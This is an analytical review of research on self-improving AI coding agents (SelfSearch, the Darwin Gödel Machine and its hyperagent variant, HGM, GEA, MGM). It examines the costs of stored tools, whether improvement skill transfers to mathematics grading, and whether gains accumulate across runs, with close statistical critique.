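A stored tool saves the agent from writing it again, but its description takes up room in the prompt on every task, including those that don't need it. Let *w* be the cost of writing the tool, *d* the cost of carrying its description through one task, and *p* the share of tasks that need it. Over *N* tasks, writing the tool afresh each time costs *Npw*, and storing it costs *w* + *Nd*. Storing is cheaper if

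*N*(*pw* − *d*) > *w*,

which is only possible if *p* is greater than *d*/*w*.

Suppose a tool is 600 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) and its description is 150. The task takes 14 model calls, and writing the tool takes one more, in which the model rereads 10,000 tokens of earlier context. These sizes are hypothetical, but the prices are the ones Yang and colleagues list for GPT-5.6 Luna: per million tokens, $0.20 for new input, $0.02 for input the provider has cached from an earlier call, and $1.20 for output.

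Writing the tool then costs 0.092¢, and including its description costs 0.0069¢ per task. Storing the tool can save money only if more than 7.5% of tasks need it. The GPT agents used line-range viewing in 40.3% of tasks, and storing a tool needed that often pays for itself after about three tasks. They used text search in 8.6% of tasks, and at that rate storing the tool takes about 90 tasks to pay for itself.

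A stored text-search tool looks less worthwhile if the agent would otherwise just use `grep`. If the `grep` command takes 30 extra tokens of output, it costs about 0.004¢, which is less than keeping the stored tool's description in context. By this estimate, the stored tool would never save money, although it might prevent mistakes or keep the output short.

The share of tasks that could use a tool also depends on which tasks the agent is likely to get. A MARC reader would be useless in most projects but could be worth keeping for an agent that works on Open Library every day. The harness could store the reader with that project and load it only there.

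Reliability may matter more than these fractions of a cent. A stored tool has at least run before, while a new one may have a bug that takes the agent several more calls to fix. But a new tool can fit the task exactly, and a stored one may lead the agent to work in a way that doesn't suit the problem.

### Keeping a tool and benefiting from it

Zhou and colleagues require that a tool improve later work, not just that the agent keep and use it. They place a step between use and improvement, in which the tool changes what the agent does. SelfSearch's logs show that its agents used their file tools, but the agents might have done the same things without them. In the Sphinx example, the agent might have found the same tests with `grep` if it hadn't had its own search tool.

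To measure what a stored skill contributes, Zhou and colleagues define the effect of removing it as

γ(*k*) = *G*(*K*) − *G*(*K* without *k*),

where *K* is the agent's collection of skills, *k* is the one in question, and *G* is the average score on a set of later tasks with a fixed budget. The same formula works for tools. The result depends on what else the agent has. Removing the search tool might make no difference while `grep` is available, and removing `grep` might make no difference while the search tool is available, but removing both could do serious damage.

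Such a test would be cheap for SelfSearch. The DeepSeek agents called text search on about 64 of the 269 tasks. If they failed an extra tenth of those without it, that would be about six more failures. A difference of six could easily be chance on the full set, but the chance variation would be about half as large on those 64 tasks alone. Running an agent on them five times with the tool and five times without it would cost roughly $14, based on the DeepSeek agents' average costs.

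## Does skill at self-improvement carry over to work other than coding?

One experiment suggests that skill at self-improvement does carry over. DGM-H agents that had evolved while reviewing papers and designing rewards for a robot later produced working graders of mathematics solutions, which the starting agent almost never did. But much of the gain probably came from getting the graders to answer in the right format, and grading solutions is a lot like reviewing papers.

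### Why coding is a special case

The DGM can use coding scores to find good editors because an agent's own harness is also code.

Unlike coding, paper review doesn't use the skills an agent needs to edit its own code. A good checklist for judging papers may raise a reviewer's accuracy, but it won't help find a bug in the code that reads the reviewer's answers. When Zhang and colleagues moved the DGM to paper review, they needed a separate task agent to review the papers, while the coding agent kept making the edits. Two task agents could therefore get very different review scores even if the coding agents that produced them were equally good at editing.

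Such skill can be narrow, as the DGM-H's best paper-review agent shows. Its code checks the name of the domain and, for paper review, loads a prompt with seven criteria for acceptance and eight grounds for rejection. If it doesn't recognise the domain, it uses a general prompt with no criteria.

Skill at making improvements could be more general. In generation 39 of one run, the DGM-H instructed its reviewer to be "rigorous and critical". It later found that such instructions were unreliable, and by generation 54 it had concluded that models need "structured processes, not attitude instructions". It then wrote a prompt that made the reviewer list a paper's weaknesses before deciding. This lesson could help with any task in which a model has to make a judgement.

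### From papers and robots to mathematics

Zhang and colleagues held back one domain to test whether this kind of skill carries over. In it, the agent grades solutions from IMO-GradingBench, a 2025 benchmark of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The agent receives each problem with a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must choose one of four grades (incorrect, partial, almost or correct). Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

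The researchers took one agent from each of the five DGM-H runs on paper review and robot rewards, and moved the whole program to the new domain. The task agent became the starting grader, and the meta agent had 50 iterations to improve it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did the grading.

The search ran as usual, except that the transferred meta agent made every edit and was never replaced by a successor. Any advantage it had over the starting meta agent must therefore have come from the earlier run. After 50 iterations, the grader that scored best on 100 validation tasks was tested on 100 new ones.

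### What imp@k measures

The measure for this test is imp@k, short for "improvement at k". Let *M* be the fixed meta agent, *A* the task agent it starts from, *G* the search procedure and *T* the set of tasks. *M* makes up to *k* new task agents from *A* and its descendants. If *E*(*X*, *T*) is the score of agent *X* on those tasks, then

imp@k(*M*, *A*, *G*, *T*) = max *E*(*A′*, *T*) − *E*(*A*, *T*),

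where the maximum is over the new task agents *A′*.

For example, suppose the starting grader scores 0.10 and the meta agent makes three new ones, which score 0.28, 0.48 and 0.52. The best gain is 0.52 − 0.10, so imp@3 is 0.42.

The experiment followed this formula except that it used validation scores to choose the best grader. If the grader with a test score of 0.48 had done best in validation, the result would have been 0.38. Choosing by validation score is better because it avoids rewarding graders for lucky test scores. With 100 tasks, a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 5 points. If 50 graders were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest test score among them would be about 11 points too high on average.

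The table gives imp@50 for the starting agents and the transferred ones, over five runs each.

| Fixed agent that made the edits | Search procedure | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |
| Agents from the hand-adapted DGM | DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |
| Starting hyperagent | DGM-H | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Transferred hyperagents | DGM-H | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

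The transferred hyperagents also started with graders that scored zero, and their final graders had a median accuracy of 63%. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader published with the benchmark, scored 67% on the same tasks. The gap is less than one standard error.

The comparison with the DGM may be unfair. Its agents had evolved with a diagnosis prompt that people had adapted to paper review and robotics. Zhang and colleagues say those agents failed at grading because they relied on this adaptation, which suggests that the grading runs used the original coding prompt. That prompt is designed to elicit ways to improve the agent's "coding ability" and relies on a GitHub issue and a set of private tests, neither of which exists in grading.

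The adapted prompt, by contrast, mentions neither papers nor robots. It has spaces for the code, a task, a report and a log, so it could probably have worked for grading unchanged. A run with that prompt would show whether the DGM-H's learned procedure is better than a general diagnosis written by a person. Without that run, the starting hyperagent is the more useful comparison.

### The reviewer or the editor?

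The gain could have come from either the task agent or the meta agent. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by undoing some of the code changes that had produced each hyperagent. To carry over the task agent alone, they removed every change to the meta agent, restoring its starting version. To carry over the meta agent alone, they removed the changes to the task agent. They then ran the same 50-iteration search.

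| Part carried over | imp@50 in each run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The meta agent alone produced the whole gain. Adding the evolved task agent did not change the mean, which is 0.606 in both of the last two rows. This is the best evidence in the field that skill at improving agents can carry over separately from skill at a task. It also rules out the simple explanation that a good paper reviewer was already close to being a good grader.

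The second row has one exception, a run in which the starting meta agent produced a gain of 0.56 after receiving an evolved task agent. The task agent's code may have served as an example, because a file with one set of instructions for papers and another for robots shows a model where to add a third for mathematics. With only one such run, the gain could also have been luck.

It also isn't entirely clear which code changes counted as changes to the meta agent. Zhang and colleagues sorted changes by the file they affected, but an agent can put a helper in a file that both parts use. They don't explain how they sorted changes to such files.

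### How much of the gain was formatting?

Like the starting paper reviewer, the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Its prompt was little more than "You are an agent", followed by the task data and a request for a response. According to documentation of the DGM-H code on Mintlify, the scoring program accepts only an exact match with one of the four words for the grades, but the data given to the agent has no field that lists them. A grader that answers "7 out of 7" therefore gets no credit, even when the expert's grade is "correct".

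The model may not have treated the task as grading. In a later run that also began with a transferred agent, an early improvement listed the four grades with definitions, which stopped the grader from trying to solve the problems itself.

A grader with no judgement could achieve between two-fifths and just over half of the 63-point gain just by using the right words. The documentation describes the task subsets as balanced. If that means the four grades are equally common, a grader that always answered "correct" would score 25%. One of the graders that the DGM-H later wrote contains different estimates, with "correct" and "incorrect" at about 35% each. If those estimates are right, always giving either answer would score about 35%.

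The individual results also suggest that formatting was the main obstacle. Of the 20 runs in the component test, eleven gained at least 0.54 and the other nine gained at most 0.19. If the meta agents had been improving the graders' judgement step by step, we would expect some gains in between. It seems more likely that each run either solved the format problem or didn't, and that o4-mini could already grade fairly well once it knew what to do.

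A transferred meta agent achieved much less when the grader it started from already used the right format. Zhang and colleagues started one from ProofAutoGrader, and 200 iterations raised the test score only from 67% to 70%. There was less room for improvement, so this doesn't prove that the meta agent was poor at improving judgement. But it does mean that 0.630 is a bad guide to how much such an agent could improve a working grader.

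A simple control would be to add a sentence naming the four grades to the starting grader's prompt, then run the same test. If the starting grader then scored 55%, that sentence would account for most of the reported gain. No one has published such a result.

Solving the format problem is still an improvement skill, and an agent that can reliably get a new task working would be useful. Until some grader scores above zero, the archive doesn't show which edits helped, so the meta agent has to work out the problem from the code and the results. The problem was solved in all ten runs with a transferred meta agent, but in only one of the ten runs with the starting meta agent.

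### The starting agent was poorly informed

The transferred agents may have needed to learn very little to beat the starting one. The starting meta agent's program receives the location of past results and the number of iterations left, as Zhang and colleagues describe. But its prompt to the model contains only the location of the code and the instruction to modify any part of it.

The Commonplace project, which builds knowledge bases for people and AI agents, noticed this in the code and discussed it in *HyperAgents*, a note from March 2026. The prompt printed in the paper's November revision doesn't mention the results either, though the model could try to find them by searching files with its shell.

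This makes it much less surprising that the starting meta agent failed to fix a formatting error. It also suggests that the evolved agents may have learned to summarise past results. If the transferred agents had the DGM-H's helper for this, or something similar, their model would have seen that every grade was wrong, and perhaps the error messages and expected answers too.

The most important thing to carry over could therefore have been the habit of looking at the results. This is good practice in any domain, and it counts in the DGM-H's favour that its agents developed the habit without being told to. But a person could add it to the starting prompt in one line, and a starting meta agent with that line would be a much stronger baseline. If that baseline did as well as the transferred agents, the evolved helpers would have done little more than fill a gap in the original prompt.

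Commonplace also argues that much of the learning in the DGM-H happens outside the agent, in the fixed program that tests new versions and chooses which ones to build on. This fairly describes the first few generations, but it can't explain the transfer result, because the starting and transferred hyperagents used the same fixed program and got very different results.

### Is grading a different kind of work?

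Reviewing a paper and grading a mathematics solution both involve reading a technical argument, looking for flaws, and choosing from a fixed set of answers. A tool that detects when a reviewer accepts nearly every paper could also detect when a grader marks nearly every solution correct, and the advice about structured processes applies to both tasks. In the later grading run, the DGM-H's improvements were mostly clearer definitions, checklists and decision rules, as they had been in paper review.

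The code's documentation on Mintlify also treats paper review and mathematics grading as similar, listing both as "preference-judgment domains", separate from games, robotics and writing proofs.

This resemblance would be a bigger problem if the evolved task agents had caused the gain, but the component test shows that they added nothing. However, a meta agent can also specialise. After 100 iterations spent partly on a judging task, it may contain advice on writing criteria and correcting biased answers, which would help with grading but not with playing a game.

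The agents had also practised on robot rewards, a very different task, so their helpers couldn't be entirely about judging papers. To measure each domain's contribution, Zhang and colleagues could evolve some agents on paper review alone and others on robotics alone, then test both groups on grading. If the robotics group did equally well, the similarity between reviewing and grading would matter much less.

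The existing code also allows harder tests. The Mintlify documentation describes a second mathematics domain, in which the agent must write a complete proof and a separate grader scores it. Because the answer is a proof rather than one of four words, a bias detector would have nothing to count. Games would be even less like paper review.

Whatever the domain, the meta agent still reads files, edits Python code and prompts, and checks whether the code runs. So the skill that carries over is partly a coding skill, even when the domain isn't coding. This overlap makes transfer easier than it would be if the meta agent had to do its own job in a new way, but it doesn't explain why the evolved meta agents beat the starting one, since both used the same model.

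### How the agents were chosen

Each earlier run had produced up to 100 new agents, and only one from each went on to the grading test. Zhang and colleagues chose the agent whose descendants had improved the most. For agent *i* with score α*ᵢ* and a set of descendants *D*, they calculated a growth score

*G*(*i*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ (α*ⱼ* − α*ᵢ*) × 0.6^*d*(*i*, *j*),

where the sum is over each descendant *j*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of generations between it and agent *i*. A child's improvement counts for 60% of its value, a grandchild's for 36%. The discount reflects the fact that an agent deserves less credit for what distant descendants achieve. Agents with fewer than three descendants were not eligible.

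Suppose an agent scores 0.30, its two children score 0.50 and 0.40, and its grandchild scores 0.60. Its growth score is (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.36)/3 = 0.096. Another agent scores 0.60 and its three children score 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, so its growth score is zero. The rule picks the first agent, even though the second scores twice as high on the task.

Choosing the most promising agent from each run is a sensible way to look for a good improver, and the choice didn't use any results from mathematics grading. The grading runs were also fresh, so an agent chosen because of a lucky, high score would have had to be lucky again. But the 0.630 result is for these chosen agents, and a typical agent from the same archive might do much worse.

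The rule may also favour skill at fixing answer formats. An agent that scores close to zero has more room for improvement than one that scores 0.60, and it gets a high growth score if its children quickly fix the answer format. The grading test then includes another format problem. Zhang and colleagues don't report the scores of the chosen agents, so it's unclear how often this happened.

The analysis scripts' documentation on Mintlify lists other ways to choose an agent, including taking the one with the highest score. Testing agents chosen in those ways, and some picked at random, would show how much the result depends on the growth score. Choosing by growth score might also be less suitable for the hand-adapted DGM, where a descendant's good performance may come more from the handwritten diagnosis than from the agent that carried it out.

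### Did tracking and memory cause the gain?

Zhang and colleagues give much of the credit to general helpers such as the PerformanceTracker and the persistent memory. Their evidence is that the transferred agents had these features and that the memory file contained sensible notes. They never removed the tracker or the memory separately; their component test replaced the whole meta agent, including its prompt, its way of reading results and any other helpers.

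The tracker may not have been very important in the grading runs. While all the graders score zero, it reports a trend of zero, which doesn't help fix the output format. The tracker might be more useful later, when the meta agent has to choose between graders that score 55% and 60%, but most of the gain probably came before that point.

Memory could have helped earlier, for example by recording that the grader must answer with one of four words, but only if the notes were kept between edits. The system restored the original meta agent before each edit. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether this also restored the agent's memory file. If it did, the agent could carry over notes about papers and robots but couldn't build up new ones about mathematics.

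Testing the helpers individually wouldn't take very much compute. By the published estimates, 50 iterations use about 22 million tokens, 16.5 million for editing and 5.5 million for grading. Removing the tracker, the memory and the summary of past results one at a time, with five runs each, would take about 330 million tokens, roughly as many as four of the main paper-review and robotics runs. I would guess that the summary matters most, but only such a test could settle it.

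### Fifty attempts can be different amounts of work

The *k* in imp@k counts attempts, which can vary in size. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that evolved agents may make more or fewer model calls in each iteration, up to a time limit. They suggest comparing methods on the same budget as a next step.

This could greatly affect the transfer result. For example, the starting meta agent might make one quick edit per iteration and stop, while an evolved one reads the results, tries three prompts and keeps the best. After 50 iterations, the evolved agent has tried 150 prompts. It has still learned a better way of working, but part of its advantage comes from using more compute. Giving the starting agent 150 iterations would then be a fairer comparison.

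The published estimates give an average cost for DGM-H runs but don't separate the starting meta agent from the transferred ones. The logs are public, so someone could count the tokens used in each run without repeating the experiment.

### Five runs, but only one new domain

Zhang and colleagues report that the transferred hyperagents beat the starting one with p below 0.05 on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but an exact two-sided test with five pairs cannot produce a p-value that low.

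According to the documentation on Mintlify, the analysis scripts make one-sided comparisons. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.031, so the result could be significant only if all five pairs favoured the transferred agents, however large the differences were.

Pairing makes little sense here, because there is no reason to match a particular run of the starting agent with a particular transferred agent. An unpaired test is more suitable and gives a stronger result. The lowest transferred result, 0.54, is above the highest starting result, 0.13. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five separate them this completely, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, and chance is not a good explanation for the difference.

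The 95% intervals always run from the lowest of the five results to the highest. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing five results from the original five, with replacement, and taking the median. If there are no ties, the lowest result is the median in about 6% of these samples, and so is the highest. Both figures are above the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval includes both results. This is a reasonable interval for a median, but it can't show how bad a rare bad run might be.

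The main limitation is that all the transferred agents came from one pair of domains and were tested in only one new domain. Repeating the experiment would make these figures more precise, but testing more new domains would be a better way to find out whether improvement skill carries over to new kinds of work in general. The same model also did the editing throughout, so it's unclear whether the evolved meta agents would help a different model.

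Zhang and colleagues limit their claims to benchmarks with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, and they write that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They also note that the source domains were narrow. Paper review was scored only on agreement with past decisions, some of which the model may have memorised, and robotics involved one robot and two tasks.

No one seems to have independently replicated the results so far, although the logs, prompts, task splits and agents are public. Commonplace objects to the claim that the DGM-H could improve at "any computable task", because people still have to write the code that loads each domain's data, formats it and scores the answers. This was also true of mathematics grading, where the benchmark came with answers from human experts, so the transferred agents didn't have to decide what a good grade was. In work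 where nobody has built such a test, an agent could still edit itself, but it would be much harder for it to tell whether the edits had helped.

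## Do the gains add up over repeated runs?

Within a single run, later agents build on earlier ones, but it is hard to tell how much this raises their scores. Agents that have been through one run probably make progress sooner in a second, but they finish at about the same level as agents that start from scratch. Nobody has yet measured whether each round of self-improvement makes the next one faster.

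### Three ways for gains to add up

Accumulation means that later improvements build on earlier ones. The term covers three different claims, and each needs its own data.

| Claim | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Later generations build on earlier ones within a run | A normal run, compared with a run of the same cost in which every edit starts from the original agent |
| A second run profits from a first | Two runs on the same new task with the same budget, one starting from evolved agents and one from the original agent |
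| Each round makes the next one faster | Improvers taken from several points in a run, each given the same starting agent and the same budget |

Suppose an agent starts out solving 20% of its tasks and gains three percentage points in each generation. After ten generations it solves 50%, whereas ten separate edits of the original agent would have produced ten agents at about 23%. These gains build on each other, but they don't speed up, because the tenth generation added no more than the first. If the agent then moved to a new benchmark and again went from 20% to 50% at the same pace as a fresh agent, its first run would not have helped with its second.

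### Inside a SelfSearch run

The SelfSearch agents built on inherited code, but code can accumulate without raising any score. This happened with the log reader, which GPT's agents never used on a benchmark task.

To find out what drives the scores, Yang and colleagues ran two reduced versions of the search. In one, the agents could not read the records of earlier editing sessions. In the other, the original agent did all the editing. It read the records and worked on the latest code in each lineage, but never used the new tools. The table gives the average success rate of the two final agents on SWE-bench Verified and how many of the 120 tasks each solved.

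| Version | GPT average | GPT tasks | DeepSeek average | DeepSeek tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0% | 90 | 81.7% | 98 |
| No records | 74.2% | 90 and 88 | 83.8% | 99 and 102 |
| Fixed improver | 74.6% | 88 and 91 | 83.8% | 99 and 102 |
| Full SelfSearch | 76.2% | 93 and 90 | 86.7% | 104 and 104 |

On average, the full search solved 2 more tasks than the fixed improver with GPT and 3.5 more with DeepSeek. Compared with the version without records, it solved 2.5 more tasks with GPT and 3.5 more with DeepSeek.

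These differences are small relative to the noise. The gap between DeepSeek's starting and final capability agents had a standard error of about 3.5 tasks. If the gaps between different versions of the search are about as noisy, averaging over two lineages lowers the standard error to roughly 2.5 tasks. The GPT differences are then at most one standard error, and the DeepSeek differences are about one and a half. All four differences favour the full search, but they aren't independent, because each full search appears in two of them. Yang and colleagues want further work on how consistently the gains arise across independent searches.

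Both reduced versions test whether an agent makes better edits when it can read old records or use its own new tools. They can't show whether inherited code helps, because both still passed code from one generation to the next. With GPT, neither version beat the starting agent after ten generations. With DeepSeek, they gained 2.5 tasks, compared with six for the full search.

Yang and colleagues kept every intermediate agent but report benchmark scores only for the last one in each lineage. Running DeepSeek's 18 intermediate agents on the same 120 tasks would be a better test of whether gains add up, and would cost about $40. It would show whether scores rose steadily or mostly in the first generation, when these agents got their basic file tools.

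### Good ancestors can have poor scores

When choosing which earlier agents to build on, the DGM favours those with high coding scores, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of skill at self-improvement. HGM, the relative of the DGM that did well on SWE-bench Lite, was developed because of doubts about this assumption. Wang and colleagues found that the score-based measures guiding the DGM and SICA correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with an agent's long-term success at producing better agents, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in that success.

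HGM therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* as

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a′*)],

where *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves and the maximum is over every agent *a′* in the clade of *a* when the search ends. E stands for the expected value, since the search could turn out in many ways. HGM cannot know this value in advance, so it pools the test results it already has:

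estimated CMP(*a*) = successes in the clade / all attempts in the clade.

In this small tree, A and B are children of the starting agent, and HGM has tested each agent on ten tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Own result | Result for its clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start | 6/10 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| A1 | A | 5/10 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| A2 | A | 4/10 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| B | Start | 4/10 | 25/40 = 0.63 |
| B1 | B | 6/10 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
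| B2 | B | 7/10 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| B3 | B2 | 8/10 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

Agent A solves more tasks than agent B, but HGM favours B because A's children got worse while B's descendants kept improving. To choose which agent to edit, HGM draws a random number for each one from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider for clades with few results, which gives less-tested agents a chance. If A and B were the only candidates, HGM would choose B about 85% of the time early in the search. Later, it narrows the distributions so that the choice depends less on chance.

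The estimate is an average, but CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. HGM reduces this mismatch by testing strong agents more often. For example, if B3 had attempted 40 tasks and solved 32, B's estimate would rise to 49/70, or 0.70.

The clade estimate correlated with long-term success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since the estimate uses descendants' results to predict how well descendants will do. For an agent without children, the estimate is the agent's own score.

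The weak correlations for single scores may partly reflect noise, because these searches test many agents on only a few tasks. But the correlations also suggest that editing an agent takes skills that bug-fixing benchmarks measure poorly. If so, a higher coding score doesn't necessarily make the next improvement easier.

HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks used in the search, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for the two older systems, which is a lead of two and four tasks. More impressively, HGM needed less than half as many CPU-hours as the DGM. The clade measure may not explain all of this difference, because HGM can also stop testing an agent after any test, while the DGM gives every new agent a batch of tests, even if the agent has just failed nine in a row.

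### Sharing discoveries between lineages

In the DGM and HGM, a new agent inherits from one parent. If one lineage invents a good search tool and another a good editor, no agent has both until one lineage also invents the other's tool. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by evolving agents in pairs.

The GEA system ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four most similar agents. An agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.12, so it ranks below one with a score of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.09, which gets 0.15. The top two agents become parents. GEA pools their past code changes with the log, patch and result of a task that each failed. A model analyzes the whole pool, and then each parent edits its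 own code.

Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, which produced as many agents as GEA. GEA's best agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the DGM's reached 56.7% and 68.3%.

The SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks, because 56.7% matches a whole number of tasks out of 60 (34) but not out of 500, and 71.0% matches a whole number out of 500 (355) but not out of 60. Both Polyglot scores fit a set of 60 tasks, with GEA's agent solving 53 and the DGM's solving 41. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, so GEA probably found a better agent, but one good run doesn't show that it usually would.

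There is also direct evidence that GEA combines tools from different parents in one agent. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvements. GEA's best agent had eight of them, five of which came from different parents, while the DGM's best agent had only five in total. Other branches of the DGM's tree had invented the missing four, one of them as early as iteration 9, but the best agent could not inherit them. The researchers chose which tools to count as important, and a different list might show a smaller gap. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that a run can lose useful discoveries when its lineages don't share them.

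The other measure, the number of earlier agents that the best agent drew on, is less informative. It was 17 for GEA and nine for the DGM, but an agent with two parents will usually have more ancestors than an agent with one, even if the second parent contributes nothing useful.

In another test, Weng and colleagues deliberately broke an agent's code. GEA repaired it in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5.0 for the DGM. But GEA's broken agent could study a working agent from its original parent group, so the result mostly shows that a working example helps with repairs.

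MGM, the Mendel Gödel Machine, also lets lineages learn from each other by comparing their logs for the same task. It picks a task that the two agents have not both solved, and the agent that failed edits itself. For example, the logs might show that the successful agent ran the tests before submitting and the other didn't. MGM never copies code from one agent into the other, so the failing agent has to work out how to adopt the habit. When choosing what to test next, MGM gives extra weight to tasks that at least one agent has failed, to make such pairs more common.

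Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model in which a task needs five parts of the harness to work and one is broken. After one failure, an agent that picks a part to repair at random has a one-in-five chance of choosing the right one. If a second task fails for the same reason and uses only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Comparing a failure with another agent's success can also narrow the search. In their simulations, MGM beat HGM whenever comparison made repairs more likely to succeed, and did no better otherwise. These simulations don't show whether comparison helps real agents.

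To test this, Liu and colleagues removed each kind of comparison in turn. Every version had a budget of 200 tests on Polyglot. The counts in the last column assume a set of 59 tasks, which is consistent with the percentages.

| Version | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 30 |
| HGM, with no comparisons | 77.9% | 46 |
| MGM, comparing one agent's logs on two tasks | 74.6% | 44 |
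| MGM, comparing two lineages on one task | 79.7% | 47 |
| MGM with both | 93.2% | 55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both comparisons contribute, and that the one between lineages matters more. Comparing only lineages solved one more task than HGM, comparing only an agent's own logs solved two fewer, and doing both solved nine more. The combined gain is surprisingly large given the separate results. Each comparison may work much better alongside the other, but with so few independent runs, it is at least as likely that the full version had a lucky run.

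GEA's agents see evidence from two agents, while the DGM's see evidence from one, so GEA might do better than the DGM just because its agents have more to read. The table helps test this because MGM's two reduced versions both read a pair of logs. The version that compared lineages solved three more tasks than the version that compared an agent with itself, which is too few to show that another lineage's experience is especially valuable.

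### A second run on mathematics grading

Zhang and colleagues claim in *Hyperagents* that improvements accumulate across runs as well as within them. They tested this by running the DGM-H for 200 iterations on grading mathematics solutions, with a meta agent that could rewrite itself. Some runs started with agents that had already evolved on paper review and robot rewards, and others with the original agent.

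The runs with transferred agents reached a median test score of 0.640 (95% interval 0.550 to 0.720), and the runs from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference of 0.03, or three solutions out of 100, is not statistically significant. The earlier transfer test, with 50 iterations and a fixed meta agent, produced a difference of 0.63.

| Starting point | 50 iterations, fixed meta agent | 200 iterations, editable meta agent |
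|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.610 |
| Transferred agent | 0.630 | 0.640 |
| Difference | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Transfer seems to help agents improve sooner much more than it raises the level they eventually reach. The transferred agents could reach 0.63 within 50 iterations, and they finished only one point higher in the longer runs. The original agents went from nothing to nearly the same level once they had more time and could change their own meta agent.

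However, the longer runs had four times as many iterations and also let the meta agent change, so it is unclear which change allowed the original agents to catch up. The extra iterations may have been enough for a chance edit to fix the format of the answers, which was the main obstacle in the shorter test. Or the original meta agent may have needed to improve itself first. The logs of the longer runs from scratch could help settle this. If those runs had already reached about 0.6 by iteration 50, the editable meta agent would be the more likely explanation.

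An agent has to fix the answer format only once, and fixing it late does not lower a run's final score. The difference after 200 iterations is therefore a better guide to whether earlier experience leads to better grading.

Even so, this experiment wasn't well suited to detecting a higher ceiling. The intervals are wide enough that the transferred agents could be around ten points better than the original ones, or somewhat worse. There may also be little room above 0.64, since even ProofAutoGrader scores only 0.67. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that gains get harder at higher scores. A task on which good agents were still far from the limit would be a better test.

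A head start can still be worth having, depending on how many tokens it takes to produce. If transferred agents need 50 iterations to reach a level that fresh agents reach only after 200, they save about 66 million tokens by the published estimates, and less if the fresh agents get there sooner. An earlier run on papers and robots uses roughly 80 million. Unless someone wanted its paper reviewers and reward functions anyway, that run would have to help with at least two new tasks to be worthwhile.

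### Starting from a grader that people built

The transferred meta agent that started from ProofAutoGrader raised the grader's accuracy on the 100 test tasks from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 iterations, a gain of only three tasks. To get a more accurate estimate, Zhang and colleagues also ran the original and improved graders on all of IMO-GradingBench, where accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

The larger sample makes it more likely that the new grader really matches the human experts more often. But the full benchmark includes the tasks that guided the search, so some of the four-point gain may not carry over to new tasks.

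The average error hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175. Dividing each figure by that grader's share of wrong grades gives an average error per wrong grade of about 0.41 for ProofAutoGrader and 0.44 for the new grader. The new grader is wrong less often, but its wrong grades tend to be further from the expert's. It is a better choice for someone who only needs exact matches, but someone who cares about the size of the errors would gain very little.

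This experiment lacks the control needed to show that a second run benefits from a first. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the original meta agent would have scored with ProofAutoGrader and the same 200 iterations. If it had also reached 0.70, the earlier run on papers and robots would have contributed nothing. Neither meta agent could gain anything by fixing the format in this comparison, so it would be more useful than another test with a broken grader.

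### Does each round speed up the next?

Self-accelerating improvement would require agents to keep getting better at improving agents, so that the same effort produces more progress in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish this, and they describe self-acceleration as a long-term motivation for the work.

The transfer test comes closest to measuring whether gains add up over repeated runs. The evolved meta agents achieved far more in 50 iterations than the original one, so the ability to improve agents increased at least once. However, the test only compares meta agents from before and after the earlier run. A single useful change, such as learning to read past results, could produce the whole difference and leave nothing for later rounds to build on.

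Progress sped up during the GEA experiments, but a switch to a stronger model could easily explain why. The model that edits the agents and solves the tasks was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first two-thirds of each SWE-bench run and the first half of each Polyglot run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after that. The switch alone doesn't explain why GEA widened its lead over the DGM in the middle and later parts of the runs, because both systems switched at the same relative point. Weng and colleagues suggest that by then GEA's archive held enough varied discoveries to combine.

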